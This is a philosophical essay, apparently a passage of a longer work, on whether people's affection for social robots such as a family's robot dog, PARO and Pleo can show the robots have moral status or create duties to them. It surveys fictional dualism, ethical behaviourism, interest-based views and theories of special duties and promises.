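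In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno uses the literature on this paradox to answer Sparrow. Someone who cries over Anna Karenina isn't misrepresenting the world, because she knows Anna never existed. If owners respond to robot pets in the same way, they aren't misrepresenting anything either, and so they aren't being sentimental. According to Kusano, Rodogno places such feelings in a "non-serious" mode of thought, which Kusano connects with the idea that an emotion can run separately from a person's other beliefs. Rodogno adds that even if feelings for fictional characters are irrational, they seem to do no harm in fiction, so it isn't obvious why they should do harm with robots. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that owners are sentimental, and argues that these cases lack what makes sentimentality bad.

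Rodogno still worries that the widespread use of robots as substitute companions could lead people to lose valuable forms of life through which they define themselves. For example, a man might think of himself as someone who looks after his ageing mother. If a robot seal keeps her contented and he gradually stops visiting, he has lost part of who he was, even if neither of them had any illusions about the seal.

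The comparison with readers works only if owners know, at some level, that they are engaged in a fiction, as Walton's players do. Kusano doubts that all owners know this. A community that takes a myth for history isn't treating it as fiction, however vividly its members imagine it, and some robot owners may be more like that community than like readers of a novel. A novel's words and a cinema's screen also separate the story from ordinary life, whereas a robot moves around its owners' kitchen.

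The robot dog's family, like most owners, probably know it isn't a real dog. They bought it, charge it, and would take it for repair rather than to a vet. But some of the dementia patients who hold PARO, the robot seal, may take it for a real animal. Rodogno's comparison with fiction doesn't cover them, and Sparrow's complaint against makers is strongest in their case, because PARO's designers knew it was for people with dementia.

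### Fictional dualism

Sweeney argues that a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it, a view she calls "fictional dualism". When a Roomba gets stuck under the sofa, the machine has no wishes, but the character its owner has imagined does, and the owner feels sorry for that character. A novel's author supplies most of a character, while a child invents a teddy bear's whole inner life. A robot falls somewhere in between, because its movements and sounds suggest a character and its owner fills in the rest.

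Sweeney accepts that what we feel for a robot may be indistinguishable from what we feel for an animal. The colonel might have felt the same if a mine-sniffing dog had lost its leg. But different kinds of thing can provoke the same feeling, so the feeling alone doesn't show that they deserve the same treatment. To decide how much weight to give it, she looks to our response to fiction. Films make audiences cry, and the distress is real, yet few people would want a law to stop screenwriters harming their characters. She concludes that our feelings for robots aren't a reason to grant them rights either.

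On Sweeney's dualism, someone who steps between the robot dog and the visitor's boot protects only the machine, which doesn't mind being kicked. The dog that minds is a fictional character, and we can't protect it any more than we can protect Anna Karenina. This answers the objection that perhaps nobody protects Anna because nobody can, whereas anyone can protect the robot dog.

In her 2021 paper, Sweeney deliberately leaves out robots that people own and have a history with, so her argument there applies to the colonel and the visitor but not directly to the family. She also leaves open whether "killing" a beloved household robot is worse than ordinary property damage. Her book *Social Robots* (2023) covers attachment, which she calls "a natural continuation of our relationship to fiction". She thinks this attachment can enhance people's lives, but she gives it no moral weight beyond that.

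### Robots as depictions

A similar theory comes from psychology and the study of language. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat a robot as a depiction, like a statue or a hand puppet. They divide every depiction into three "scenes". In Michelangelo's *David*, these are the block of marble, the marble seen as a figure, and the biblical warrior viewers are meant to imagine. In a robot, they are the machinery, the machinery seen as depicting a character, and the character.

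People can switch quickly between responding to a robot as a character and responding to it as a machine. Clark and Fischer describe a robot called Smooth, which drove up to three Danish adults and offered them water in English. One of them, whom they call Beth, took a glass. When the robot said "Cheers!", she raised the glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms to raise one with. Then she turned her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been very rude if Smooth had been a person. On Clark and Fischer's account, Beth responded first to the character and then to the machine, without changing her mind about what Smooth was. Similarly, if a robot's finger breaks off, its owner may be sad because the character is in pain or because the machine needs repairing.

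Sweeney agrees with Clark and Fischer on a great deal, but she is recommending a way of thinking about robots, partly because she believes that granting robots rights would make them less useful. Clark and Fischer claim to describe how people already think, which evidence could refute. Malle and Zhao (2023) complain that Clark and Fischer sometimes make a philosophical claim, that robots *are* depictions, and sometimes a psychological one, that people *conceive* of them as depictions. The first claim could be true even though the second is false of anyone who mistakes PARO for a living seal.

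The psychologist Kurt Gray objects in a co-written commentary (2023) that people treat something that moves and talks as a real social agent with a mind, not as a representation of one. Beth's toast fits either theory. Her switch to Danish fits Clark and Fischer's better, but one woman's behavior in one encounter can't settle the matter. Asking people may not settle it either. In *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, Rueben (2023) suspects that people may be barely aware of interpreting a robot as a depiction, which would make their reports about it incomplete or wrong.

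The disagreement affects whether pity for a robot is fitting. If Clark and Fischer are right, people pity a character who does suffer within the story. If Gray is right, people pity the machine because they credit it with a mind it doesn't have, so their pity is unfitting.

### Why people rescue robots but not film characters

These comparisons with fiction all have difficulty explaining why some people's feelings for robots move them to act, as ordinary emotions do. Cinema audiences stay in their seats while the hero is tortured, but people in Geneva shielded their Pleos, and the colonel called off a test. *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023), a commentary on Clark and Fischer, raises this problem, since feelings for robots should resemble feelings for characters in films or novels if robots are depictions. The commentary still defends the view that they are.

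One reply is that the comparison with cinema fails because people can reach a robot but not the hero of a film. Clark and Fischer themselves class robots with dolls, puppets and ventriloquists' dummies, which people interact with. A girl whose brother is hitting her teddy bear can snatch it away from him as part of the game. Perhaps the people who shielded their Pleos were doing something similar, since they had just been playing with them. This explanation doesn't fit the colonel, who wasn't playing.

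Sweeney also replies that teenagers who pull the limbs off a robot really do break something, whereas no real leg is damaged when someone stabs James Bond in the leg. People often dislike watching things being destroyed, even the windows of a house that is due for demolition. So some of those who protect robots may be protecting an object rather than a character. That could be part of what moved the colonel, although he called the test inhumane, a word people don't usually use for waste.

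Some rescues may also be automatic, like flinching or covering one's eyes in a cinema. The woman who removed her Pleo's battery said that she had acted on instinct, and she was embarrassed about it. Someone playing a game has no need to be embarrassed by a move in it, so her embarrassment suggests an alief, a response that she didn't endorse once she thought about it.

Probably no single explanation covers all these cases. But even if the objection succeeded, it wouldn't help the affection argument, because an emotion can strongly motivate someone without being fitting. A man with a phobia may climb out of a window to escape a harmless spider. If people rescue robots out of ordinary pity rather than pity within a fiction, we can't defend them by comparing them to readers of novels, and Sparrow's charge that they are mistaken becomes harder to answer.

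### What this means for the affection argument

If pity for a robot is unfitting, then by definition the robot isn't suffering, so the pity can't be evidence that the robot has moral status because it suffers. People who loved real dogs and concluded that dogs matter were responding to something real in the dogs. A robot dog whimpers because a sensor triggers the sound, and this fully explains a family's pity for it. The family would feel the same pity whether or not the robot was suffering, so their pity isn't evidence that it is. The robot might still have moral status on some other ground, but the pity isn't evidence for that either.

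An unfitting feeling also seems a poor basis for a duty. The man with the phobia has no duty to run from the spider, however frightened he is. A defender of the affection argument would do better to rely on attachments that can be fitting, like the woman's attachment to her grandmother's ring. That attachment gives her good reason to look after the ring, but it would be strange to say that she owes the ring this care.

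Now suppose that the feeling is fitting, but only within a fiction. In the family's story, the dog feels the kick, and the visitor is cruel to it. But duties within a story don't apply to people outside it. A reader can be convinced that Vronsky ought to have treated Anna Karenina better without having any duty to her himself. If the visitor kicks the robot dog, he damages a machine and spoils a story the family enjoyed, and they can complain about both. But the dog he hurt exists only in the story, so he has wronged no actual dog.

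## Whether something that cannot suffer can be owed kindness

Even if the dog in the family's story is fictional, the machine in their kitchen is real and can be damaged. Someone could therefore say that people owe kindness to the machine itself rather than to the character, even though the machine feels nothing. Many philosophers think this makes no sense because of what kindness is.

### The argument from interests

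The main argument against owing kindness to robots starts from Aristotle's definition of kindness:

1. To be kind to something is to act for its good.
2. Only a being with interests has a good of its own.
3. Only a sentient being has interests.
4. The robot dog is not sentient.
5. So nobody can be kind or unkind to the robot dog, and nobody can owe it kindness.

The same reasoning covers protection from harm, since harming something means making things go worse for it.

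The link between interests and a good of one's own comes from Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). Feinberg asked why a "mere thing" such as the Taj Mahal can't have rights. People ought to look after the Taj Mahal, but they do it for those who admire the building or take pride in it. He thought that interests arise from wants, aims and urges, and a building has none, so nobody can act for its sake. He thought it as senseless to call a rock unworthy of rights as to say that it has them. He also denied that trees have conscious wants, and concluded that there is "no possibility of kind or cruel treatment of trees".

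The philosopher Peter Singer is the best-known defender of the claim that interests require sentience. He argues that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road, but a stone doesn't, because it can't suffer. In a passage quoted in utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to his book *Animal Liberation*, he calls sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". Singer drew this boundary to include animals, but it excludes the robot dog as well as the stone.

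### Damage, harm and wrong

To damage a thing is to break it or make it work less well. To harm someone is to set back her interests. To wrong someone is to break a duty owed to her. These often happen together, but they don't have to. A builder who knocks down an old garden wall damages it without harming it. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may harm her rival without wronging him, because she doesn't owe him protection from competition. A guest who reads his host's diary wrongs her even if nothing bad comes of it.

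If the visitor kicks the robot dog and cracks its leg, he has damaged the dog, and he has harmed and wronged the family that owns it. But if the interests argument is sound, he has not harmed or wronged the dog.

Suppose he instead kicks a woman under general anaesthetic. She feels no more than the robot dog, and the bruise may fade before she wakes. Yet he has obviously wronged her, which might suggest that feeling isn't what matters.

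The interests argument, however, requires only that a being *can* feel, not that it is feeling something now. Before she lost consciousness, the woman had wishes about what people may do to her body, and she will have them when she wakes. Something can also harm her without her feeling it. Feinberg imagines that somebody spreads lies about him in a distant part of the country and that he never finds out. He thinks this would still injure him, because he has an interest in his reputation as well as in avoiding distress. The robot dog has no such interests, because it has never cared what happens to it and never will.

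The difference is harder to explain if the patient will never wake up. Feinberg felt "driven unavoidably" to the view that a patient who has permanently lost all awareness no longer has interests, so any duty to keep him alive is owed to other people. He made an exception for wishes the patient expressed beforehand, which can still bind us as a will does. Perhaps this exception explains why kicking such a patient would be wrong, since hardly anybody would want that done to his body.

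But it doesn't explain why it would be wrong to kick a baby born without any capacity for consciousness, who has never wished for anything. Many people are certain that this would wrong the baby. If they are right, a being can have moral status without interests, and the reason must be something else, such as that the baby is human or is somebody's child. The robot dog isn't human, so only an explanation based on relationships, the relational view, could give it moral status. Even then, the affection argument is about kindness, and the duty to the baby looks more like respect, because nothing we do can benefit a baby who will never experience anything.

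### Interests without feelings

Joseph Moore, writing about a new edition of *Animal Liberation* on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, calls the claim that interests require sentience the philosophically weakest part of Peter Singer's argument. Someone who rejects that claim could argue that living things, and perhaps artefacts, have a good of their own without feeling anything. They could also argue that wanting things is enough to have interests, even for a being that feels neither pleasure nor pain.

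A drought seems bad for an oak, whether or not anyone cares about the oak. Feinberg replied that "need" can mean either that a thing won't work without something or that going without would be bad for it. A car needs petrol only in the first sense. Feinberg thought the same was true of plants' needs, because he believed that plants' functions come from human interests. For example, gardeners who pinch off a bush's dead flowers say that the bush is flourishing, although they are frustrating its natural tendency to produce seeds.

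This works well for garden shrubs, but not for an oak in a forest that nobody has ever visited, because no human interest gave its roots the function of drawing up water. Feinberg dismissed talk of flourishing weeds as irony or metaphor, which seems too quick.

If the oak does have a good of its own, it is hard to deny that artefacts have one too. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls it a "central dogma" of environmental ethics that organisms have interests that deserve moral consideration and artefacts don't. On one common account, the oak's roots have their function because drawing up water helped earlier oaks survive. But designers also select parts for what they do. If a drought is bad for the oak because it stops the roots from doing what natural selection favoured them for, a flat battery is bad for a robot dog or a torch in much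 the same way.

A review of Basl's book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* presents his argument as a dilemma for people who think that every living thing matters morally. They must either give up the idea that organisms without sentience have a welfare, or grant moral status to many things that nobody wants to grant it to. Basl doesn't conclude that we should be kind to artefacts such as torches. Some philosophers reply that an oak builds and repairs its own parts, whereas a robot dog needs a technician to repair it. If that difference matters, it supports the oak's claim to moral status but not the robot's. According to *Consider the Xenobot*, environmental ethicists still disagree about organisms and ecosystems, but almost all regard technological artefacts as mere things.

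Calling something "good for a robot" seems to mean either that it serves the robot's function or that it would be good for the robot if the robot were alive, and neither gives anyone a reason to act for the robot's sake. The colonel's mine-clearing robot, for example, was built to step on mines and lose its legs. If whatever serves its function is good for it, then each explosion was good for it, and the colonel harmed it by stopping the test. Most people would say instead that the explosions were bad for it, but it is hard to see why staying intact would be good for a robot built to be blown up, unless we are thinking of it as an animal.

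Desire may be a better basis for interests than function. Singer and Feinberg agree that a stone has no interests, but Singer ties interests to suffering and enjoyment, whereas Feinberg ties them to desires, which he thinks require something like a belief about how to satisfy them. On Feinberg's account, a machine that really wanted things could have interests even if it felt nothing, although he probably never had such a machine in mind. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 works and found that scholars most often invoked sentience or consciousness as the criterion for moral consideration, but that some favoured autonomy, rationality or moral reasoning.

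The family's robot dog doesn't seem to meet these standards either. It goes to the door because it recognises a face, and Feinberg denied that a creature merely "wound up" to pursue something has a desire for it. A robot that made plans and changed them when they failed would have a stronger claim to kindness. But a satnav also works out a new route when the driver misses a turn, and nobody thinks the driver has wronged it. Anyone who thinks a robot can be owed kindness for its agency, even if it has no feelings, has to say what it needs beyond the ability to change its plans. If success or failure must matter to the robot, it is difficult to explain what that means without appealing to feeling.

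The philosopher Luciano Floridi's "information ethics", which Harris and Anthis describe, does cover today's robots, because it gives everything that exists some intrinsic moral value as an informational object. But that includes the visitor's boot, so the theory gives the family no special reason to be kind to their dog.

### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

The interests argument also assumes that we can tell that the robot dog isn't sentient. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, replies that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has about sentience, in robots as in animals. He calls his view "ethical behaviourism":

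1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher accepts that minds exist and that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being moral status, but his claim is about how we know whether a being is sentient. Nobody can observe a dog's pain, so we infer it from the way the dog yelps and recoils. If that behaviour is enough for us to grant the dog moral status, he thinks, we must either accept the same behaviour from a robot or reconsider why we accepted it from the dog. He asks us to imagine someone who learns that her husband of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy, with a silicon-based biology. The husband is as loving as ever, and Danaher thinks it would be remarkably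 cruel to decide that he no longer matters.

For a robot that behaved like an animal, this could mean a duty not to damage it, erase its memory or even switch it off without a strong moral reason.

One objection is that somebody designed the robot dog to whimper. Danaher quotes the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who argued that as long as we can explain a robot's behaviour by its programming, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that a being's origins don't settle its moral status. Parents may one day choose their children's genes in detail, and those children will matter as much as any others.

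He adds that we would need evidence to call a robot's pain fake, and that this evidence would have to come from more of its behaviour. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg, and you see him jumping up and down the next day, you have reason to think he was pretending. You would have no such reason if he limped everywhere and complained to everyone.

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, answers with a case very like the family's. When a real dog screams and shrinks away from a kick, the best explanation is that it feels pain, but when a robot dog does the same, a better explanation is that its makers designed it to simulate these reactions. Smids argues that the makers needed only the behaviour and that nobody knew how to build the pain. He doesn't claim that a designed being could never feel. His argument also shows why Danaher's comparison with genetically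 engineered children fails, since such a child would cry for the same reason as any other child.

Smids also points out that real dogs share ancestors with us and have similar nerves and brains, so we have evidence beyond their yelps that they can suffer. He thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore such evidence when judging a robot.

Danaher has a partial answer, because he counts everything observable as "behaviour", including brain activity. But then if the family open up their robot dog and find a sensor that triggers a recording, that is also behavioural evidence, and it counts against the dog being in pain. Danaher and Smids therefore hardly disagree about the dog, unless Danaher uses a narrower definition, in which case he would have to disregard the sensor even though everyone in the house knows about it.

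The robot dog may well fail Danaher's test. If it whimpers when the visitor kicks it but then trots back to him to be stroked, its behaviour is inconsistent with pain, like that of the friend who was seen jumping. Danaher suggests chickens and mice as a low standard of comparison, and he concedes that even the most sophisticated robots of his day might not meet it. Manufacturers could make the dog limp after a kick and act afraid of boots. But the more closely they copy an animal's behaviour to win over buyers, the weaker that behaviour becomes as evidence that the robot feels anything.

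### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, also appeal to consistency, but they don't limit the comparison to behaviour:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them.
2. There could be AIs that don't differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
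3. So there could be AIs that deserve as much moral consideration as human beings.

They think that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so being made of silicon or built in a factory doesn't count against a robot. The AIs they have in mind would reason like people and be capable of joy and suffering. They also mention a weaker version of the argument, with mammals in place of human beings, that would protect a robot dog with the same inner life as a real one.

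It doesn't protect the family's robot dog, because a real dog feels the kick, which is an obvious relevant difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza treat ASIMO, a humanoid robot made by Honda, the same way. Schwitzgebel saw it perform at Disneyland and found it so cute that he would have been very reluctant to blow its head off with a shotgun, though he might have enjoyed doing that to his glitchy laptop. Yet he and Garza assume that ASIMO is no more conscious than a laptop. They take his reluctance as a warning against putting too much weight on feelings that superficial features can produce.

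They allow that social relationships may be directly relevant to moral status, so someone could argue that five years with a family gives the dog a property that matters. This argument would again be relational and would need its own defence.

### If the robot might be able to suffer

In 2025, Schwitzgebel and Sebo wrote that sentient AI might arrive soon or never. Some theorists tie consciousness to biology and think that current kinds of AI could never have it. But Schwitzgebel and Sebo note that even the best-known sceptics generally allow that some artificial system could be conscious, though perhaps it would have to be alive. Schwitzgebel and Garza had already pointed out that theories of consciousness range from the view that everything in the universe is conscious to the view that only mature humans are, and only in their more reflective moments. With so much disagreement, it is hard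 to justify saying there is exactly zero chance that the robot dog can suffer.

If there is some chance that the dog can suffer, we can conclude only that the visitor *probably* can't be unkind to it. He would risk causing it pain for a moment's fun. Danaher cites several philosophers who think that when we are unsure whether a being has moral status, we should err on the side of including it, because leaving out a being that matters is worse than including one that doesn't. That seems right for the visitor, who gives up almost nothing by not kicking the dog. It is less clearly right when caution would take time or money from people and animals who certainly can suffer.

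The chance that a robot can suffer has to depend on something about the machine. A sensor that sets off a recorded whimper is no better evidence of pain than a doorbell. Someone who worries about a robot dog because everything in the universe might be conscious should worry about the doorbell too. A robot whose control system resembled a brain in ways that matter under some theory of consciousness would deserve more caution, even if it never made a sound.

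Uncertainty also makes it harder to know what would be kind. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a sentient AI that screams in apparent agony when it feels joy. People sometimes misread animals, but machines can be harder to read because engineers can attach any sound to any state. Even if the robot dog felt something when the visitor kicked it, the whimper would be poor evidence of what it felt, and stroking its head afterwards might not comfort it.

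This reason for caution does not depend on affection. An identical robot dog switched on in a warehouse, where nobody has grown fond of it, is as likely to be sentient as the family's, so people have just as much reason to be cautious about kicking it.

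## Whether affection can create a duty to its object

The dog in the warehouse and the dog in the family's kitchen are the same model, and the only difference is that the family loves one of them. The first two readings of step 2 have different implications for the two dogs. If the family's love is evidence of moral status, it is evidence about both dogs, since loving a machine doesn't change how it works. If the love creates a duty, the family have a duty to their own dog and none to the other.

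### Emotions as perceptions of value

Affection can be evidence only if it works somewhat like eyesight, and several philosophers think that emotions do. Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, describes two friends looking at a gorilla in a zoo. Both judge it dangerous, but one is afraid while the other trusts the bars and stays calm. Then the calm one notices that the cage door is open. She already believed that the gorilla was dangerous, but now she feels it. Döring calls emotions "affective perceptions" and argues that they can justify a judgement without inference, as seeing a lemon justifies believing that it is yellow. In another of her examples, which Milona (2021) quotes, someone feels indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler. On this view, being indignant means experiencing the punishment as wrong.

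Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, defends a similar theory but adds that emotions are perceptions of value "unless they misfire". Like sensory experiences, emotions arise automatically, usually in response to something in the world, and can persist when we know better. The two lines in a well-known optical illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal, and a tiger can still frighten us from behind solid bars. But sometimes the feeling is right and the judgement is wrong. Someone walking down a dark street may feel afraid while telling herself that she is safe, when she is actually in danger.

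This helps the affection argument. When the younger child strokes the robot dog, her tenderness presents it as precious and in need of care. Her parents may say it's only a machine, but perhaps her feeling is more accurate than their opinion. Tappolet thinks a judgement based on an emotion is justified until we find a reason to doubt it. She also thinks emotions make us aware of value only in favourable circumstances, when nothing interferes.

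The theory is controversial. *Are emotions perceptions of value?* argues that the value we seem to find in an emotion's object may come from outside the emotion. If so, the child's tenderness might only reflect an idea she already had about the dog, perhaps from its name or an advertisement, and would then add no evidence of the dog's value.

### Feelings that a designer can produce

Even if Döring and Tappolet are right about emotions in general, affection for robots poses a problem because somebody has arranged the circumstances in which it arises. Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, observe that almost all designers of social robots try to make users identify with the robots, often by making them humanlike and more rarely animal-like. They also note that the more human we take something to be, the readier we are to give it moral value.

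A hunter does much the same with a wooden duck. Ducks tend to land where they see other ducks, which works well on most ponds. On the hunter's pond, a duck's landing no longer shows that other ducks are on the water.

Affection for the robot dog fails as evidence of moral status for the same reason pity did. It would be evidence only if families were more likely to feel it for a robot dog with moral status than for one without. But if a factory built a second robot dog with the same eyes, tail and whimper, and with real feelings, families would become just as fond of it as of the first. Affection is therefore no evidence of moral status, whatever moral status depends on, unless large eyes and a recorded whimper are enough for it.

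Quick, in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, denies that people who respond to these cues are misperceiving anything. The argument has four premises:

1. Feelings for robots are as genuine as feelings for people.
2. Experiencing something as an "experiencing Other" is the same kind of experience whether or not it has an inner life.
3. When we see an action as intentional, we see it as coming from such an Other.
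4. We owe moral consideration to whatever we experience in this way.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Edith Stein, who pointed out that someone can genuinely love a person she is quite wrong about. Quick bases the fourth on Max Scheler's account of brutality as disregarding an experience that one has registered in feeling. The visitor is brutal if he sees the robot dog as hurt and kicks it anyway, but not if he sees only a machine, in which case Quick thinks he has made no moral mistake.

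But Quick also says that it is wrong to dehumanise someone by treating her as a mere log. A man who really sees a woman as a log hasn't registered any experience to disregard, yet he still wrongs her. So what he owes her must depend on something about her, not on how he experiences her. If something similar were true of the robot dog, the visitor would owe it consideration even when he saw only a machine.

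### Whether the same doubt applies to babies and dogs

Babies also have large eyes and round heads, and people have bred dogs for appealing faces. If we can learn nothing from affection for a robot because such features produce it, the same might seem true of affection for babies and dogs.

One reply is that showing what causes a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* makes this point about evolutionary explanations of our loyalty to friends and family. Natural selection may also explain why we accept basic rules of logic, and few people doubt the rules for that reason. Babies still matter even though we can explain why we find them endearing. Such an explanation only means that we need other evidence for the belief.

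We have plenty of evidence besides their cries that babies and dogs feel pain. A baby has nerves and a brain much like an adult's, and every adult who can describe pain was once a baby. Dogs share ancestors and much of their nervous system with us, as Smids pointed out. A dog that makes no sound may still have a broken rib, and a vet can find it and treat the pain. But if a family disconnects their robot dog's speaker, they remove the only thing that suggested it was in pain.

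In nature, small size, clumsiness and large eyes are more reliable signs that something needs care than they are among manufactured objects. Before toys existed, most things with these features that people met were young animals, so tenderness was a reasonable guide to what needed care.

Affection can also lead people to evidence by making them pay attention. A woman who loves her dog notices that it has been eating slowly and finds a bad tooth. Her love made her look, but the tooth is the evidence that the dog needs help, and a stranger could check it. After five years of the same attention, the robot dog's family might know that one hip motor sticks in cold weather. If they had found signs of a mind instead, those signs would count as evidence, and people who weren't fond of the robot could check them too.

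### Love and special duties

Even if affection isn't evidence of a duty to the dog, it might create a special duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a promise to remind a friend that he gave up alcohol for Lent. The duty comes from the promise and not just from what the friend is, but the entry adds that he must be a moral patient for anyone to owe him anything.

If that is correct, the family's affection can't create a duty to the dog unless the dog already has moral status. A defender of the affection argument could object that this assumes the answer, so we need to examine how affection is supposed to create the duty.

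The philosopher Harry Frankfurt came closest to step 2. He thought that love need not respond to any value in its object. His children were valuable to him because he loved them, and his love gave him reasons to act for their good. People can love countries and ideals too, so perhaps he would have accepted that a family can love a robot. But only those who love have such reasons, and Frankfurt didn't present them as moral duties. A man who loves sailing has a reason to go sailing, but he doesn't wrong sailing or anyone else if he stays at home.

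In *Love as a moral emotion*, Velleman (1999) models love on Kant's idea of respect, as a response to a value that a person has whether or not anyone loves her. This explains why love and duty so often go together, but the duty doesn't come from the love. If the robot dog has no such value, the family's love can't be a response to it.

Niko Kolodny instead holds that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her", as quoted in the blog post *On “Love as Valuing a Relationship”* (2007). This would explain why the family wouldn't swap their dog for an identical new one. Wong, in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, builds on Kolodny to explain how love can outlast the qualities that first inspired it, and the family may well love their dog more now that its paint has worn off. But having a reason to love the dog doesn't by itself give them a duty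 to it.

Samuel Scheffler's argument tries to get from one to the other:

1. We have good reason to value some of our relationships with other people for their own sake.
2. To value a relationship in this way is partly to see it as a source of special duties.
3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special duties.

The argument requires a good reason to value a relationship, so strong feelings alone don't create a duty. A man infatuated with a newsreader he has never met may feel more for her than many husbands feel for their wives, but he has no special duties to her. Even a good reason may not create a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of neighbours who set up a reading group and declare that everyone nearby belongs to it. You might benefit from joining, but you do nothing wrong by skipping the meetings.

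Scheffler is also writing about relationships with people. The family may have good reason to value their life with the robot dog, but this doesn't show that they owe the dog anything, since the woman had good reason to value her grandmother's ring and didn't owe anything to the ring.

### What a relationship adds

Simon Keller sorts theories of special duties by whether they ultimately base the duty on the agent's own projects, the relationship, or the other individual in it. The first two kinds of theory could cover a family's robot dog, since looking after it may be one of the family's projects and their life with it may be valuable. But these theories have trouble explaining even our duties to people. If your friend is drowning, you should save her because of what will happen to her if you don't, not because her death would end the friendship.

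Diane Jeske thinks a relationship can ground a duty by itself, whether or not the relationship is valuable. One objection is that a relationship gives no reason for any particular action until we add a fact such as "she needs help". A family can say of their robot dog "it's our dog", but even with a real dog we would still need to know whether it was hungry or ill. The corresponding fact about the robot is that its battery is flat, which matters to the family but not to the robot.

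If special duties rest on the individual, we have to explain why a friend's need should matter more to you than a stranger's. A popular answer is that relationships strengthen reasons we already have. On this view, a stranger's need gives you some reason to help, and friendship multiplies the weight of that reason when a friend has the same need. If nothing can go well or badly for the robot dog, the weight is zero, and it stays zero however much five years of affection multiply it.

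Loyalty is a hard case for this theory. Friendship can't intensify a weak reason to be loyal to everyone, because nobody has such a reason. A defender might therefore say that the family owe their dog loyalty. People do talk of loyalty to a ship or a football club, but a disloyal person lets down the ship's crew or the club's supporters.

Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, argues that only loving relationships ground special duties of this sort, and that such a relationship between two capable adults requires desires on both sides. Because that condition applies only to capable adults, it doesn't exclude robots, just as it doesn't exclude newborn babies. A robot dog still differs from a newborn in having no desires, since a newborn wants milk and warmth even if it doesn't yet love anyone.

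### Four cases

A six-year-old loves her teddy bear as much as anyone loves a robot dog. If affection is evidence of moral status, her affection is as good evidence for the bear's status as a family's is for its robot dog's. If affection creates duties, she owes the bear kindness and may wrong it by leaving it on a train. Hardly anyone believes that the bear has moral status or that she owes it kindness. A defender could reply that the robot dog responds to its family, whereas the bear, as Sweeney says, contributes nothing to its own character beyond its appearance. But this reply bases the duty on responsiveness rather than affection, so it applies equally to the dog in the warehouse, which would respond to anyone who switched it on.

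An orphan in an institution where nobody is fond of him has as strong a claim to kindness as any other child, and perhaps a more urgent one because nobody else is meeting it. Yet if affection makes moral status more likely, its absence must make it at least slightly less likely, and the staff's indifference would then count against him. The staff owe him kindness even though they feel no affection for him, so affection isn't necessary for the duty. A defender of step 2 can accept this, because step 2 says only that affection is sufficient. But whatever gives the orphan his claim is also present in children whose parents adore them, so we can't use those children to show that affection creates duties.

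A man buys a puppy, adores it for a year and then loses interest. He still has to feed it or find it another home, because he took the dog on, it depends on him, and it will suffer if he neglects it. If his duty came from his affection, he could escape it by letting the affection fade. The duty doesn't depend much on their shared history either, since he already had to feed the puppy on its second day. After ten years, though, giving the dog away might be worse than giving away a new puppy, because the old dog would miss him.

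Finally, suppose the family's younger child loves the robot dog, while her brother considers it an appliance. If their feelings are perceptions, at least one of them is misperceiving, but we can't tell which from the cues they both respond to. If feelings create duties, she owes the dog protection and he doesn't. She also owes her best friend things that her brother doesn't, but he still has a duty not to hit her friend. Special duties to people and animals come on top of general duties that everyone has to them. With the robot, the girl would have a special duty to something that her brother may treat as he likes, provided he doesn't upset her.

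Affection could be sufficient for a duty to its object only if people felt it solely for things that already have moral status, or if affection itself gave things that status. The first condition is false, because children love teddy bears, which have no moral status. The second, which might hold if affection gave a thing a good of its own, would mean that a girl could make it possible to wrong her bear by loving it, and that this would no longer be possible once she outgrew it. The relational view avoids some of this difficulty by appealing to more than one person's feelings, but it needs a separate defense.

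### Promises to a robot

The strongest defence of the family appeals to what they have done rather than what they feel. They brought the dog home, named it and told the children it was one of the family. The mother once told it, "We'll never throw you away." People can bind themselves this way, with or without words. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) notes that commitments to friends can be tacit and that we don't choose our commitments to our parents.

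Inviting someone to depend on you can also create a duty to them. A swimmer who starts towing a tired man to shore can't let go halfway because she is bored, especially if other rescuers have turned back. The philosopher Robert Goodin traced special duties in general to a duty to protect the vulnerable. The robot dog depends on the family to charge and repair it, as their phones do, but this doesn't make it vulnerable, because it can only be damaged, not harmed.

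The idea of tacit agreement also has a practical difficulty. Sweeney points out that PARO's whole appeal is that it can comfort people who can't look after a living thing. If a patient tacitly agreed to look after PARO by holding it every day for a month, she would take on the very responsibility it was meant to spare her.

An explicit promise seems harder to dismiss, because a promise can create a duty that didn't exist before. But a promise gives someone a claim, which that person can normally give up. Suppose a software update makes the robot dog say, "It's all right, you can switch me off now." If the mother owed her promise to the dog, this ought to release her. Yet the dog would say it because an engineer had added a recording, and the engineer has no power to release her.

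Like social robots, babies and dogs can't release anyone from a promise, and philosophers still dispute whether we can make promises to animals. But a man who tells his dog he'll be home by six has a reason to be there by then, whether or not the promise binds him, because the dog will be hungry.

The mother may have made a promise to someone else. If her daughter was listening, the mother has probably promised her, and the daughter can release her years later by saying she no longer minds what happens to the dog. Similarly, a son who agrees, at his dying father's request, to look after his father's robot breaks his word to his father if he throws the robot out the next week.

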